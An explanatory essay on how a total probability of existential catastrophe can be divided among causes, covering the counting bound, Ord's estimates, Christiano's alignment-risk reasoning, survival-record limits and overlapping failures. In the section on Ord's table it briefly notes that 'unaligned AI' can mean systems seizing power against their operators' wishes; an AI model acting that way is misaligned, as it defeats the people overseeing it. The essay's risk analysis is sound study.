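# Dividing a probability of catastrophe among its possible causes: how the number of causes limits each one, and when the limit is loose

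## What it means to divide a probability of catastrophe among causes

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole often estimate the probability of a very large disaster within a century or so. Many then divide that probability among causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. If every catastrophe is assigned to exactly one cause, the entries must add up to the total, so a long list cannot give every cause a large share. Specifically, the k-th largest entry can be at most the total divided by k (the counting bound). How much this limit matters in practice depends on what the entries measure, which varies from list to list.

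Here, a catastrophe is a disaster of some stated kind, such as the death of a tenth of humanity or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. An existential catastrophe is the most severe kind. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 commentary by the researcher Michael Aird, explains that this definition covers extinction and also a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. The time horizon is the date by which the catastrophe must happen to count. The total probability, P, is the probability that a catastrophe of the stated kind happens by that date, from any cause. *Total existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives a reason for comparing hazards by their contributions to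 such a total: existential catastrophes are all roughly equally bad, so the hazards differ mainly in probability.

Dating a catastrophe also requires a convention. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord dates it to when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that is the last moment at which a deflection mission or a stockpile of food could still have worked.

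Most figures in this field are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given their evidence. The alternative is to treat a probability as a frequency in past observations, but nobody can calculate P from a record of past human extinctions. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, judge the frequency approach to be of limited use for events without the right kind of record. Subjective probabilities still have to obey the rules of arithmetic. Someone who gives A 10% and B 10%, holds that A and B cannot both happen, and then gives "A or B" 30% has made a mistake, whatever the evidence.

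### Exclusive events and independent events

Two events are mutually exclusive if at most one of them can happen. A single die can show a one or a two, but not both on the same throw. For such events the addition rule is simple: the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Where both can happen, the sum counts the overlap twice, and the general rule takes it out once:

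Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

Independence is a different property. Two events are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other, so Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B). Rolls of two separate dice are independent, so the chance of at least one six is 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/36, or 11/36, a little less than the sum of the two probabilities, 12/36.

Two mutually exclusive events with positive probability are never independent. If A and B exclude each other, Pr(A and B) is zero, while Pr(A) × Pr(B) is greater than zero. For example, learning that a die shows a one cuts the chance that it shows a two from a sixth to zero, so the two outcomes are strongly dependent. The two ideas are easy to confuse because ordinary speech calls both sorts of event "separate". Adding up the probabilities of a list of causes to get P treats the causes as exclusive, while multiplying together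 the chances of escaping each hazard treats them as independent, so the two methods give different totals.

### Assigning a catastrophe to one cause

Hazards can occur together and cause one another, so treating them as mutually exclusive causes requires a rule that assigns each catastrophe to one of them. For example, a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic could happen in the same decade, and the war might cause a laboratory to lose control of the pathogen. According to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), most studies treat existential risk as a set of distinct threats, although global catastrophes tend to combine an initial disaster, a breakdown that spreads it and a failure to take adequate precautions.

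One such rule attributes the catastrophe to the first sufficient cause, the earliest event that would have been enough by itself. This suits existential catastrophe well, since humanity can lose its potential only once, but the result depends on how the catastrophe is dated. Suppose warming passes a point of no return in 2080 and a pandemic kills everyone in 2090. Ord's dating would attribute the catastrophe to climate change, while dating it by the deaths would attribute it to the pandemic. The rule also gives no answer when no single event was sufficient, as when humanity could have survived a war or a harvest failure alone but not both.

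A rule that picks the main cause can handle that case, but it requires judging which contribution was larger, and reasonable analysts may disagree. Alternatively, a list can include a separate row for combinations of causes. The entries add up to P under any of these rules, but they differ from one rule to another.

People often report three different quantities under the same heading, and a small example can separate them. Suppose that hazards A and B are independent and that either is enough to cause a catastrophe. Over the next century, A has a 20% probability of occurring and B has a 10% probability. Then the probability that both occur is 2%, that only A occurs is 18%, and that only B occurs is 8%, so P, the probability of catastrophe, is 28%.

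| | Failure probability | Cause share | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 20% | 19% | 18 points |
| Hazard B | 10% | 9% | 8 points |
| Sum | 30% | 28% | 26 points |

The failure probability is the probability that a given failure occurs, whether or not others do. B's failure counts even if A has already caused the catastrophe. These figures sum to more than P because both include the 2% probability that A and B occur together. The cause share is the probability that a catastrophe happens and the rule assigns it to that cause. The table uses the first sufficient cause and assumes that A comes first in half of the cases where both occur. A rule that always treated A as the main cause in those cases would give shares of 20% and 8%, which also sum to 28%. The removal effect is how far P would fall if one cause were eliminated and nothing else changed. P would fall 18 points to 10%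 without A, and 8 points to 20% without B. These effects sum to less than P because eliminating one cause does not prevent a catastrophe that the other would have caused anyway.

Only the cause shares are defined to add up to P, so the counting bound applies directly only to them. The three columns have similar values in this example because the overlap is small. They would differ more if a shared condition, such as poor coordination between states, made both failures more likely at once.

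### Ord's table

*The Precipice* contains the best-known division of this kind, a table of Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Aird (2020) lists all the rows in a database of published risk estimates.

| Cause | Ord's estimate (2020) | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
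| Unforeseen anthropogenic (human-made) risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
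| Sum of the rows | about 1 in 5.3 | 19.0% |
| Ord's stated total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The rows add up to 2.3 percentage points more than the stated total. Rounding could account for all of the difference, since an unrounded figure of 7.7% for AI would eliminate it without any other change. Ord warns in the caption that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

Overlap might also explain why the rows add up to more than Ord's total of 1 in 6. If the rows are failure probabilities and the hazards are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is about 82.2%, which makes P about 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6. That rounds to 1 in 6, whereas the plain sum rounds to 1 in 5. The fit is slightly better, but it is weak evidence of what Ord meant when the estimates could be off by a factor of three. The wording of the rows suggests a different reading. Each row gives the chance of an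 existential catastrophe *from* the named source, and only one such catastrophe can happen because humanity can lose its potential only once. The rows therefore read most naturally as cause shares. Wiblin read them that way in the interview and added them up to one in six, though he used a rough "1 in 30 or 1 in 20" for everything outside the main hazards. The first figure gives a total of 16.9% and the second 18.6%.

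The total can also exceed the sum of the named causes. Aird's database includes a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The median estimates for eight named causes add up to 17.6%, even though that sum probably counts nuclear war twice, once on its own and once as part of all wars. Unlike Ord's estimates, which have a row for unforeseen risks, the eight causes include no entry for everything not named. Medians also may not add up across a group, even when each respondent's estimates do.

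The borders between rows are less clear than a reader might assume from the figures. According to Aird, "other anthropogenic risks" combines dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird found no exact definition of "unaligned AI" and set out several possibilities, from systems that seize power against their operators' wishes to systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator. One of them is AI that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect of its intended use. A war that began that way could be counted in either the AI row or the nuclear row, and neither row has a definite size until someone decides which.

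Ord also guessed at some removal effects, and they differ a good deal from the rows. War between great powers has no row, but Ord guesses that about a tenth of the total risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. The row for climate change is 0.1%, while Ord guesses that removing the problem would reduce the total risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Part of that reduction would come from people working on other risks once they no longer had to work on climate change, so it is broader than a removal effect with nothing else changed. A removal effect can still be larger than the corresponding share, unlike in the example of A and B, because one hazard can make others worse.

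Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his total probability of catastrophe, 1 in 6, allows for the efforts humanity will probably make as the dangers become obvious. If people mostly kept ignoring the risks, Ord's figure would be about 1 in 3.

These estimates are all from 2020. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that the originals were "rounded off (usually to the nearest factor of 10)" and that none had moved that far. Even the talk is now old for AI, which accounts for more than half of the total risk in the table.

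### Where the numbers come from

Ord derived some of the estimates in the table by multiplying other probabilities. The 10% for AI combines a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 0.1% for nuclear war combines a 5% chance of full-scale war with a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. These component probabilities are still judgements, and Ord does not expect readers to feel compelled to share them.

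Estimates of catastrophic risk often rely on subjective opinion. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The methods included extrapolation from records of impacts or eruptions, fault trees (diagrams that work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could produce it), surveys of experts, and panels whose members revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They rated unaided individual opinion low to medium for rigour and very low for its handling of uncertainty. Formal models do not remove the problem. Two estimates of the danger of a pandemic from influenza research differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both used the same simple model.

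Whether such errors matter depends on how the estimates are used. Rowe and Beard point out that someone setting priorities may need to know only which of two catastrophes is more probable. But any argument from a total probability to its parts requires roughly correct figures, because a ranking cannot be added up.

Beard and colleagues describe one of the more careful ways of forming an opinion about a risk, which is to split it into mutually exclusive threats and judge each in turn. They like this method because others can then see which judgement to revise when new evidence comes in. As of 2020, they had found no one in the existential risk literature who had done it well.

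## The case that few causes can be large

The counting bound takes two lines to prove. Suppose that k causes each have a cause share of at least t. Those k shares then come to at least kt, while all the shares together come to P. Therefore

kt ≤ P, and so t ≤ P/k.

Taking t as the k-th largest share gives the bound. The proof uses only the fact that each catastrophe counts towards exactly one cause, so the bound holds whatever the causes are, even if one makes another more likely.

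If P is 20%, at most two causes can have a share of 10% or more, and at most twenty can reach 1%. The bound is therefore a useful check on estimates made one at a time. An analyst who gives five hazards a share of 10% each has accepted a total of at least 50%, perhaps without noticing. Knowing the largest share also tightens the limit on the others. If one cause has 10 of the 20 percentage points, the rest have 10 points between them, so the third-largest share can be at most 5%, compared with 6.7% under the plain bound.

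A single cause's share can be far above the average, which is P divided by the number of causes on the list. If forty causes have a total of 20%, the average is 0.5%, but one cause could have 19% while the other thirty-nine divide the last percentage point. The number of causes limits a given cause only if the others are at least as likely. To show that climate change has a share of at most 2% when P is 20%, someone would have to find nine other causes that are each at least as likely, and adding thirty improbable ones to the list would not help.

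The bound is a maximum, not an estimate. The k-th largest share reaches it only if the k largest causes are equally likely and account for all of P. The rows of Ord's table add up to 19%, so the bound on the fifth-largest cause is 3.8%, but Ord gives that cause 0.1%.

### From a limit to a starting probability

The bound is also useful for judging a hazard that nobody has examined yet. Suppose there are 100 candidate causes and P is 20%. At most two of them can have a share of 10% or more, so a candidate picked at random has at most a 2% chance of having a share that large. An analyst who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates should therefore start with a probability of at most 2% that any given one is that large.

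Evidence about the particular hazard can then raise that probability. Moving from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 50% requires evidence that is 49 times as probable if the hazard is large as if it is small. Such evidence is strong but not extraordinary. One positive result from a medical test that detects 98% of cases and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people is equally strong evidence.

The starting figure depends on how the causes are listed. Twenty candidates would give 10% instead of 2%, and splitting or merging causes changes the number of candidates. The figure also assumes that the cause is chosen at random, but people rarely choose hazards to study that way, and whatever drew their attention to one may already be some evidence that it is large.

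### Christiano's version

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, contains an informal version of the argument. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had guessed that failure to align AI (to build systems that try to do what people want) makes the future 10% worse in expectation. When the interviewers asked why his figure was lower than other people's, he answered in part that "most things can't destroy the expected value of the future by 10%". If many things could, he reasoned, no value would be left in the end.

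The expected value of the future is the average of how good each possible future would be, weighted by its probability. A 10% cut in expected value could therefore be a 10% chance of losing everything or the certain loss of a tenth of the future's value. Expected value is a broader measure than the probability of catastrophe because it also counts futures that are disappointing but not catastrophic.

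Another difference is that cause shares add, while Christiano's cuts multiply, because each cut removes a tenth of whatever the others have left. After n cuts of size c, (1 − c)^n of the value remains. A hundred cuts of 10% leave 0.9^100, or about 1 part in 38,000. Christiano first guessed a thousandth in the interview, so the correct figure supports his point more strongly.

The same formula gives the maximum number of cuts if a given amount of value survives. If at least half survives, there can be at most six cuts of 10%, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. There can be at most three cuts of 20%, because 0.8^3 is 0.51 and 0.8^4 is 0.41. The table compares these limits with those from simple addition.

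| Value that survives | Most 10% cuts, adding | Most 10% cuts, multiplying | Most 20% cuts, adding | Most 20% cuts, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 50% | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| At least 10% | 9 | 21 | 4 | 10 |

The two methods nearly agree when the total loss is small and diverge as it grows. Multiplying never brings the value all the way to zero, so the limit comes entirely from the belief that much of the value survives, and a pessimist may not share that belief.

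If the hazards are independent and each cut is a chance of losing everything, the cuts are failure probabilities and the product is the chance of escaping every hazard. Christiano's version then limits failure probabilities, while the counting bound does not. This limit requires independence, because hazards that tend to occur together mostly destroy the same futures and leave more value in the others.

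Christiano repeated the argument in December 2021 in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Christiano now estimated that a failure to align AI makes the future "10% or 20% worse", and considered this one of the worst things in prospect, though still a minority of humanity's total shortfall. Christiano again reasoned that "You can't have that many 20% hits". The larger figure makes the limit stricter, since a future that keeps half its value has room for six 10% hits but only three 20% hits.

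Filan asked whether the figure assumed that alignment had failed. Christiano answered that it was unconditional, an average over success and failure, and that the loss would be close to 100% if humanity failed as badly as possible. The argument depends on the figure being unconditional, because any number of hazards could each be ruinous if they happened, but only a few can be both ruinous and fairly likely.

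### How Christiano still reached 10%

In the 2019 interview, Christiano started from the limit. Before hearing any argument about AI, a person might think that few things are so damaging, and that people who build an AI will probably build one that tries to do what they want. Christiano then considered the arguments for raising that low starting estimate.

One argument is that nobody yet knows how to build a very capable AI that will reliably do what people want, and current techniques may not extend that far. Christiano also described two more specific difficulties. Developers might be unable to tell whether a system is doing the right thing, even if they know what the right thing is. Or they might have no test for whether an action was right, so they could not select for systems that act rightly. Christiano thought these arguments made a real problem about twice as likely as not, but did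 not see how they could justify a probability of 90%.

Christiano weighed this against a series of what he called saving throws, a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that lets a player escape harm. If there is a real problem, people may cope with it just by trying. Researchers may solve it on paper in advance, which Christiano gave at least a one in three chance. If they don't, people may decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. Finally, even an unaligned AI might not be so bad, though this possibility contributed little to Christiano's estimate.

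Catastrophe requires all of these to fail, so their chances of failing multiply. Christiano gave numbers for only two of the steps, but the product could easily be near 10%. Take a 2/3 chance that there is a real problem and a 2/3 chance that nobody solves it on paper. Then suppose, purely for illustration, an even chance that trial and error fails and an even chance that people build the systems anyway. The product is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, or about 11%.

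Christiano did not think simple multiplication was quite right. The saving throws are correlated, because a civilisation too incompetent to solve the technical problem is also more likely to fail at coordinating. But strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so partial success in several areas may be enough.

Christiano described the 10% as made up and said that asking again would produce different numbers. The figure covers only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI does not even try to do it, so it leaves out much of what people usually mean by AI risk. Even so, Christiano expected it to be higher than the estimates of almost everyone outside the field but lower than those of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment. Christiano's later estimates of the danger from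 AI were higher.

So even Christiano, who put the argument forward, counted AI among the few large causes. The limit affected how much the specific arguments had to establish. Christiano also did not treat 10% as a reason for complacency. In the interview he guessed that a thorough effort might reduce it to 5%, and that one additional person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction. This would be worth 1 part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which he considered a good deal.

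### A total that needs no list of causes

In all these examples the total comes from somebody's judgement. For natural extinction, researchers can use evidence to limit the total without identifying any causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, inferred a limit from how long humanity has survived. They rejected the approach of listing natural hazards and combining estimates for each, because the estimates are very uncertain and nobody can be confident that the list is complete. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists found many of the known hazards only in the last hundred years, and that there is no particular sign that they are running out of new ones to find. Humanity's survival record also covers undiscovered hazards, because our ancestors faced them too.

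The method assumes that extinction has a constant annual rate, μ. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−13.8), about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the first rate as a nearly certain upper limit and the second as an upper limit that deserves modest confidence, and both limits would be lower if humanity's record were taken to start earlier.

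| Start of the record | Length | Limit with modest confidence | Limit with near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

The one in ten and the one in a million are how probable the record is at a given rate, relative to how probable it is at a rate so low that survival was almost certain. They are not probabilities that the true rate is above the limit, which also depend on what someone believed before looking at the record.

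New evidence has since lengthened the shortest record. A 2022 paper, *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, matched a layer of volcanic ash above one set of the Ethiopian fossils to an eruption of the Shala volcano. The eruption's date gives the fossils a minimum age of 233,000 years, plus or minus 22,000. By the same formula, the two limits become about 1 in 101,000 and 1 in 17,000 a year. These are only slightly tighter than before, and the limits depend much more on whether we count from the first modern humans or from the whole genus.

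According to *Summary of The Precipice*, an EA Forum digest of Ord's book, the natural risk of extinction is below 0.34% per century with extreme confidence, and the best guess is below 0.05%. The annual limits of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 correspond to about 0.7% and 0.11% per century. The figures differ mainly because they use different standards of proof. The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is about 1 in 900 at a risk of 0.34% per century and 37% at 0.05%, so our survival would not be surprising if the risk were 0.05%.

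### Whether survival is good evidence

Our long record of survival might reflect only luck, because a species that had died out could not study its own record. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second process to the model, the development of the ability to make scientific observations, and considered only histories in which that ability developed before extinction.

If the ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small. Even if it takes extremely long to arise on average, the near-certain limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the more modest one by a factor of less than 2. This is because, if extinction were very frequent, most species that produced scientists would have done so early and would look back on a short record. Our long record is therefore still evidence against very frequent extinction.

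The correction becomes large only if it is practically impossible for scientists to appear early in a species' history. If a species always needed 200,000 years to produce scientists, every observer would find a record at least that long, and the record's length would provide no information about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered such a rigid timetable implausible. As evidence, they cited art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that the timing of human development was not fixed, though it does not show that science could have come equally early.

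They also compared the limit with records that our survival could hardly have distorted. A high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. The typical species in the human lineage lasted 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. The mammal rate and the lineage durations are both consistent with the limits from 200,000 years of human survival.

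### What the limit implies for a single natural hazard

No natural hazard can have a larger cause share than all natural hazards together. With a total of 1 in 87,000 a year, the largest share can be at most that, and by the counting bound the tenth-largest can be at most 1 in 870,000. These limits also apply to undiscovered hazards.

The limit also constrains how deadly a known kind of event can be. One recent estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur once every 17,000 years. If every such eruption caused extinction, the extinction rate would be about five times the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. So at most about a fifth of these eruptions can be fatal to humanity, or about one in fifty using the record of the whole genus. Ord estimates a 1 in 200 chance per century of such an eruption and a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of an existential catastrophe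 from one, which happen to imply the same proportion of one in fifty.

Ord's estimates for four natural hazards add up to about 0.02% per century, which is well within the 0.11% limit from 200,000 years of survival but nearly twice the 0.011% limit from the record of the genus. His total does not necessarily conflict with the lower limit, because his estimates cover an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. *Summary of The Precipice* attributes most of the risk from supervolcanoes to such a collapse, and the survival of Stone Age hunters is poor evidence about how likely one is.

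For some hazards, direct evidence supports a much lower figure than the survival record can. Astronomers believe they have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and none will hit Earth this century. The chance of such an impact in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million, and Ord put the risk for the coming century at a hundredth of that or less. The frequency of mass extinctions also points to a lower total. There have been five major ones in about 540 million years, or roughly one chance in a million per century. If only an event on that scale could kill a species as widespread as ours, the survival limits are far too high.

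### Hazards that have grown

The survival record limits the risk only from hazards that have stayed the same or declined. Modern travel, for instance, could spread a natural disease much further than in the past. Even then, the old limit shows how much the risk must have grown for a higher estimate to be true. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered the claim that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction in a given year. For that to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by more than 14 under their most cautious limit, or by more than 870 under their most optimistic one. Most of the risk would then come from modern conditions, so justifying the higher figure would take evidence about those conditions.

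The record provides no such baseline for wholly new hazards. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, those odds would imply an extinction risk in 1962 more than four times the most cautious limit on the risk from all natural hazards combined.

A natural total does limit one kind of human-made hazard. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy or sterilise a whole planet. Vacuum decay is the hardest to rule out. Empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state, and the collapse would spread at the speed of light. Nobody could observe this happening elsewhere and survive, so Earth's long history is only weak evidence that it is rare.

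Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation instead. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If such catastrophes were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before their region of space was destroyed. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time by the chance that a region had survived until then. If catastrophes were less than 1.1 billion years apart on average, fewer than one in a thousand observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded that the total rate is at most about one per billion years.

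That total also limits the risk that a particle accelerator might set off such an event. Cosmic-ray collisions resemble those in accelerators, and a report on the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States suggested that natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often. Dividing one in a billion by a thousand gives an annual risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion. The calculation works because the natural hazard is much more common than the artificial one. Tegmark and Bostrom did not extend it to nuclear war or engineered microorganisms, which become possible only with particular technologies.

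## The case that shared causes make the limit loose

The counting bound limits cause shares but not failure probabilities, which people often want to know. An example is the probability that governments lose control of an engineered pathogen, whatever other disasters occur. Several researchers argue that hazards have much in common, especially their dependence on how well the world cooperates. If one bad condition can produce many failures together, each failure may be far more likely than its cause share.

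### Boole's inequality

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is Boole's inequality, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole. Suppose that any one of n failures is enough for a catastrophe, that no catastrophe happens without at least one of them, and that their probabilities are f₁, f₂, …, fₙ. Then

P ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.

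The sum counts an outcome with three failures three times, while P counts it once. So the sum equals P only if the failures never coincide.

P also cannot be smaller than the largest failure probability, because that failure is enough by itself. So P lies between the largest of the probabilities and their sum, or 100% if the sum is greater than that. These are called the Fréchet limits, and they hold however the failures are related. In the earlier example, hazards A and B had failure probabilities of 20% and 10%, so P had to be between 20% and 30%. It was 28% if the failures were independent. If the rows of Ord's table are failure probabilities, the total could be anywhere from 10% to 19%.

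Now suppose an analyst believes that P is 20% and that there are ten equally likely failures. By Boole's inequality, the probabilities of the ten failures add up to at least 20%, so each is at least 2%. Each is exactly 2% only if the inequality holds as an equality. P/n is therefore the lowest possible average of the failure probabilities, whereas it is the exact average of the cause shares.

### A limit that allows for overlap

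A correct limit on failure probabilities must account for how often failures coincide. The overlap number, m, is the average number of sufficient failures present when at least one is present. If half of all possible catastrophes involve one sufficient failure and half involve three, m is 2.

The average number of failures across all outcomes, including those without a catastrophe, is the sum of the failure probabilities, because each failure adds one to the count whenever it occurs. We can also calculate that average from P. The count is zero if there is no catastrophe and averages m if there is one, so the overall average is mP. Therefore

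f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ = mP.

The rest of the argument is the same as for the counting bound. If k failures each have a probability of at least t, then kt ≤ mP, so t ≤ mP/k. The k-th largest failure probability is therefore at most mP/k, and no failure's probability can exceed P. If P is 20%, at most two failures can have a probability of 10% or more when there is no overlap, and at most six can when m is 3.

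When m is 1, the corrected rule is the same as the counting bound. When m is at least k, mP/k is at least P, so counting the causes adds nothing, because a failure that is sufficient for catastrophe already cannot be more likely than catastrophe.

The counting bound always holds for cause shares, although it can be far above the true value. It can be false when applied to failure probabilities. Suppose that P is 20%, that ten failures always occur together, and that the same one always comes first. If we assign each catastrophe to the first sufficient cause, that failure has a share of 20% and the other nine have shares of zero. The bound allows the second-largest share to be as high as 10%, so it is correct but loose. Applying the bound to the failure probabilities would wrongly limit the tenth to 2%, when all ten are 20%.

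### When overlap matters

The size of the error depends on P and on how the failures are related. If ten failures each have probability f and no two can occur together, then f = P/10. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all ten is (1 − f)^10, so f = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10). If they always occur together, f = P.

| How the ten failures are related | Each failure if P is 20% | Overlap number | Each failure if P is 90% | Overlap number |
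|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 2% | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| Independent | 2.2% | 1.1 | 20.6% | 2.3 |
| Always together | 20% | 10 | 90% | 10 |

When P is 20%, treating independent failures as mutually exclusive makes little difference to the estimate for each one, because two improbable failures seldom occur in the same century by chance. When P is 90%, the same mistake more than halves each estimate, because failures this likely often coincide even when they are unconnected.

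Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely can therefore ignore overlap between independent failures, but not overlap between strongly connected ones. The total probability and the number of possible failures don't determine how strong the connection is. If ten equally likely failures have a 20% chance that at least one happens, each could have any probability from 2% to 20%.

### An example with poor coordination

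A common cause is a condition that makes several failures more likely at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that coordination between states will be poor over the coming century, and that any one of ten possible failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Each failure has a 50% chance of occurring if coordination is poor and a 0.5% chance if it is good. The failures are independent once we know the state of coordination.

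The probability of each failure is an average over the two states:

f = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.104, or 10.4%.

If coordination is poor, the chance of escaping all ten failures is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so catastrophe is almost certain. If coordination is good, the chance of escaping is 0.995^10, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance of catastrophe. Therefore

P = 0.2 × 0.999 + 0.8 × 0.049 = 0.239, or 23.9%.

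The ten failure probabilities add up to 104%, so m is 1.04/0.239, or about 4.4. The average catastrophe in this world involves more than four failures, any one of which would have been enough to cause it. If the rule for assigning catastrophes treats the ten failures alike, each has a cause share of 2.4%.

| | Each failure | Sum over the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 10.4% | 104% |
| Cause share | 2.4% | 23.9% |
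| Removal effect | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

The counting bound limits the tenth-largest share to 2.4%, and here it is tight. An analyst who read 2.4% as the chance that a given failure occurs would underestimate that chance by a factor of 4.4. The failures cannot be mutually exclusive, since their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If they were independent and just as likely, P would be 67% instead of 23.9%. The shared condition concentrates the failures in the same fifth of possible centuries and leaves the others fairly safe. Learning that one failure has occurred raises the probability of any other from 10.4% to 48%, mainly because the first failure is strong evidence that coordination is poor.

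The example also shows how much Christiano's version of the argument depends on independence. It has ten possible failures, each with a probability of 10.4%, yet about 76% of possible futures escape catastrophe. If the failures were independent, the multiplication rule would allow at most two of them, because three would reduce the share of futures that escape to 72%.

Eliminating one failure lowers P by only 0.4 points, because when coordination is poor, at least one of the other nine almost always occurs. Making coordination reliably good lowers P by 19 points, to 4.9%. Eliminating nine of the ten failures would lower it only to 10.4%.

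These results depend on a very strong common cause, since poor coordination makes each failure a hundred times as likely. If it made each failure only ten times as likely, raising the probability from 0.5% to 5%, each failure would have an overall probability of 1.4%, P would be 11.9%, and m would be only 1.2. The cause shares would be 1.2% each, so mistaking them for failure probabilities would do little harm. Even so, making coordination reliably good would lower P by 7 points, compared with 1 point for eliminating a single failure.

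A common cause can therefore be very important without producing much overlap. For m to be large, several failures must each be likely when the shared condition is bad, not just more likely than before. Arguing that coordination matters a great deal is therefore not enough to show that the counting bound is badly misleading about failure probabilities.

### Whether catastrophes have separate causes

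In the post *Existential Risk is a single category*, Rafael Harth objects to dividing the total by cause at all. Harth points out that existential risk is the probability of a set of outcomes, and that the definition of those outcomes doesn't mention causes. Suppose nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilisation, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. Harth argues that whether this counts as nuclear risk or bioterrorism has no definite answer and doesn't need one, and that what matters is how much each factor contributes to existential risk of any form.

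Harth applies this to the common remark that climate change is not an existential risk but might add to other existential risks. People who say this treat direct and indirect effects as different in kind. But someone deciding whether to work on climate change wants to know how much the work would reduce existential risk, and a reduction of one percentage point matters equally whether it comes directly or through a long chain of events. According to Harth, the phrase "existential risk from climate change" usually refers instead to the probability of ending up in a world where climate change is the easily recognised primary cause of the catastrophe.

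Harth argues that a cause with a small share can still contribute a lot to the total. Nuclear weapons contribute the same amount whichever rule we use to assign shares. This criticism does not disprove the counting bound, which holds for the shares under any such rule.

Gideon Futerman goes further in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam. Futerman describes a "simple" approach in which people identify the most important hazards and work on each more or less separately. Asking which existential risk is the biggest makes sense on this approach because it treats the hazards as nearly independent. Futerman contrasts this with a "complex" approach, in which much of the danger comes from the connections between food, finance, trade, politics and climate.

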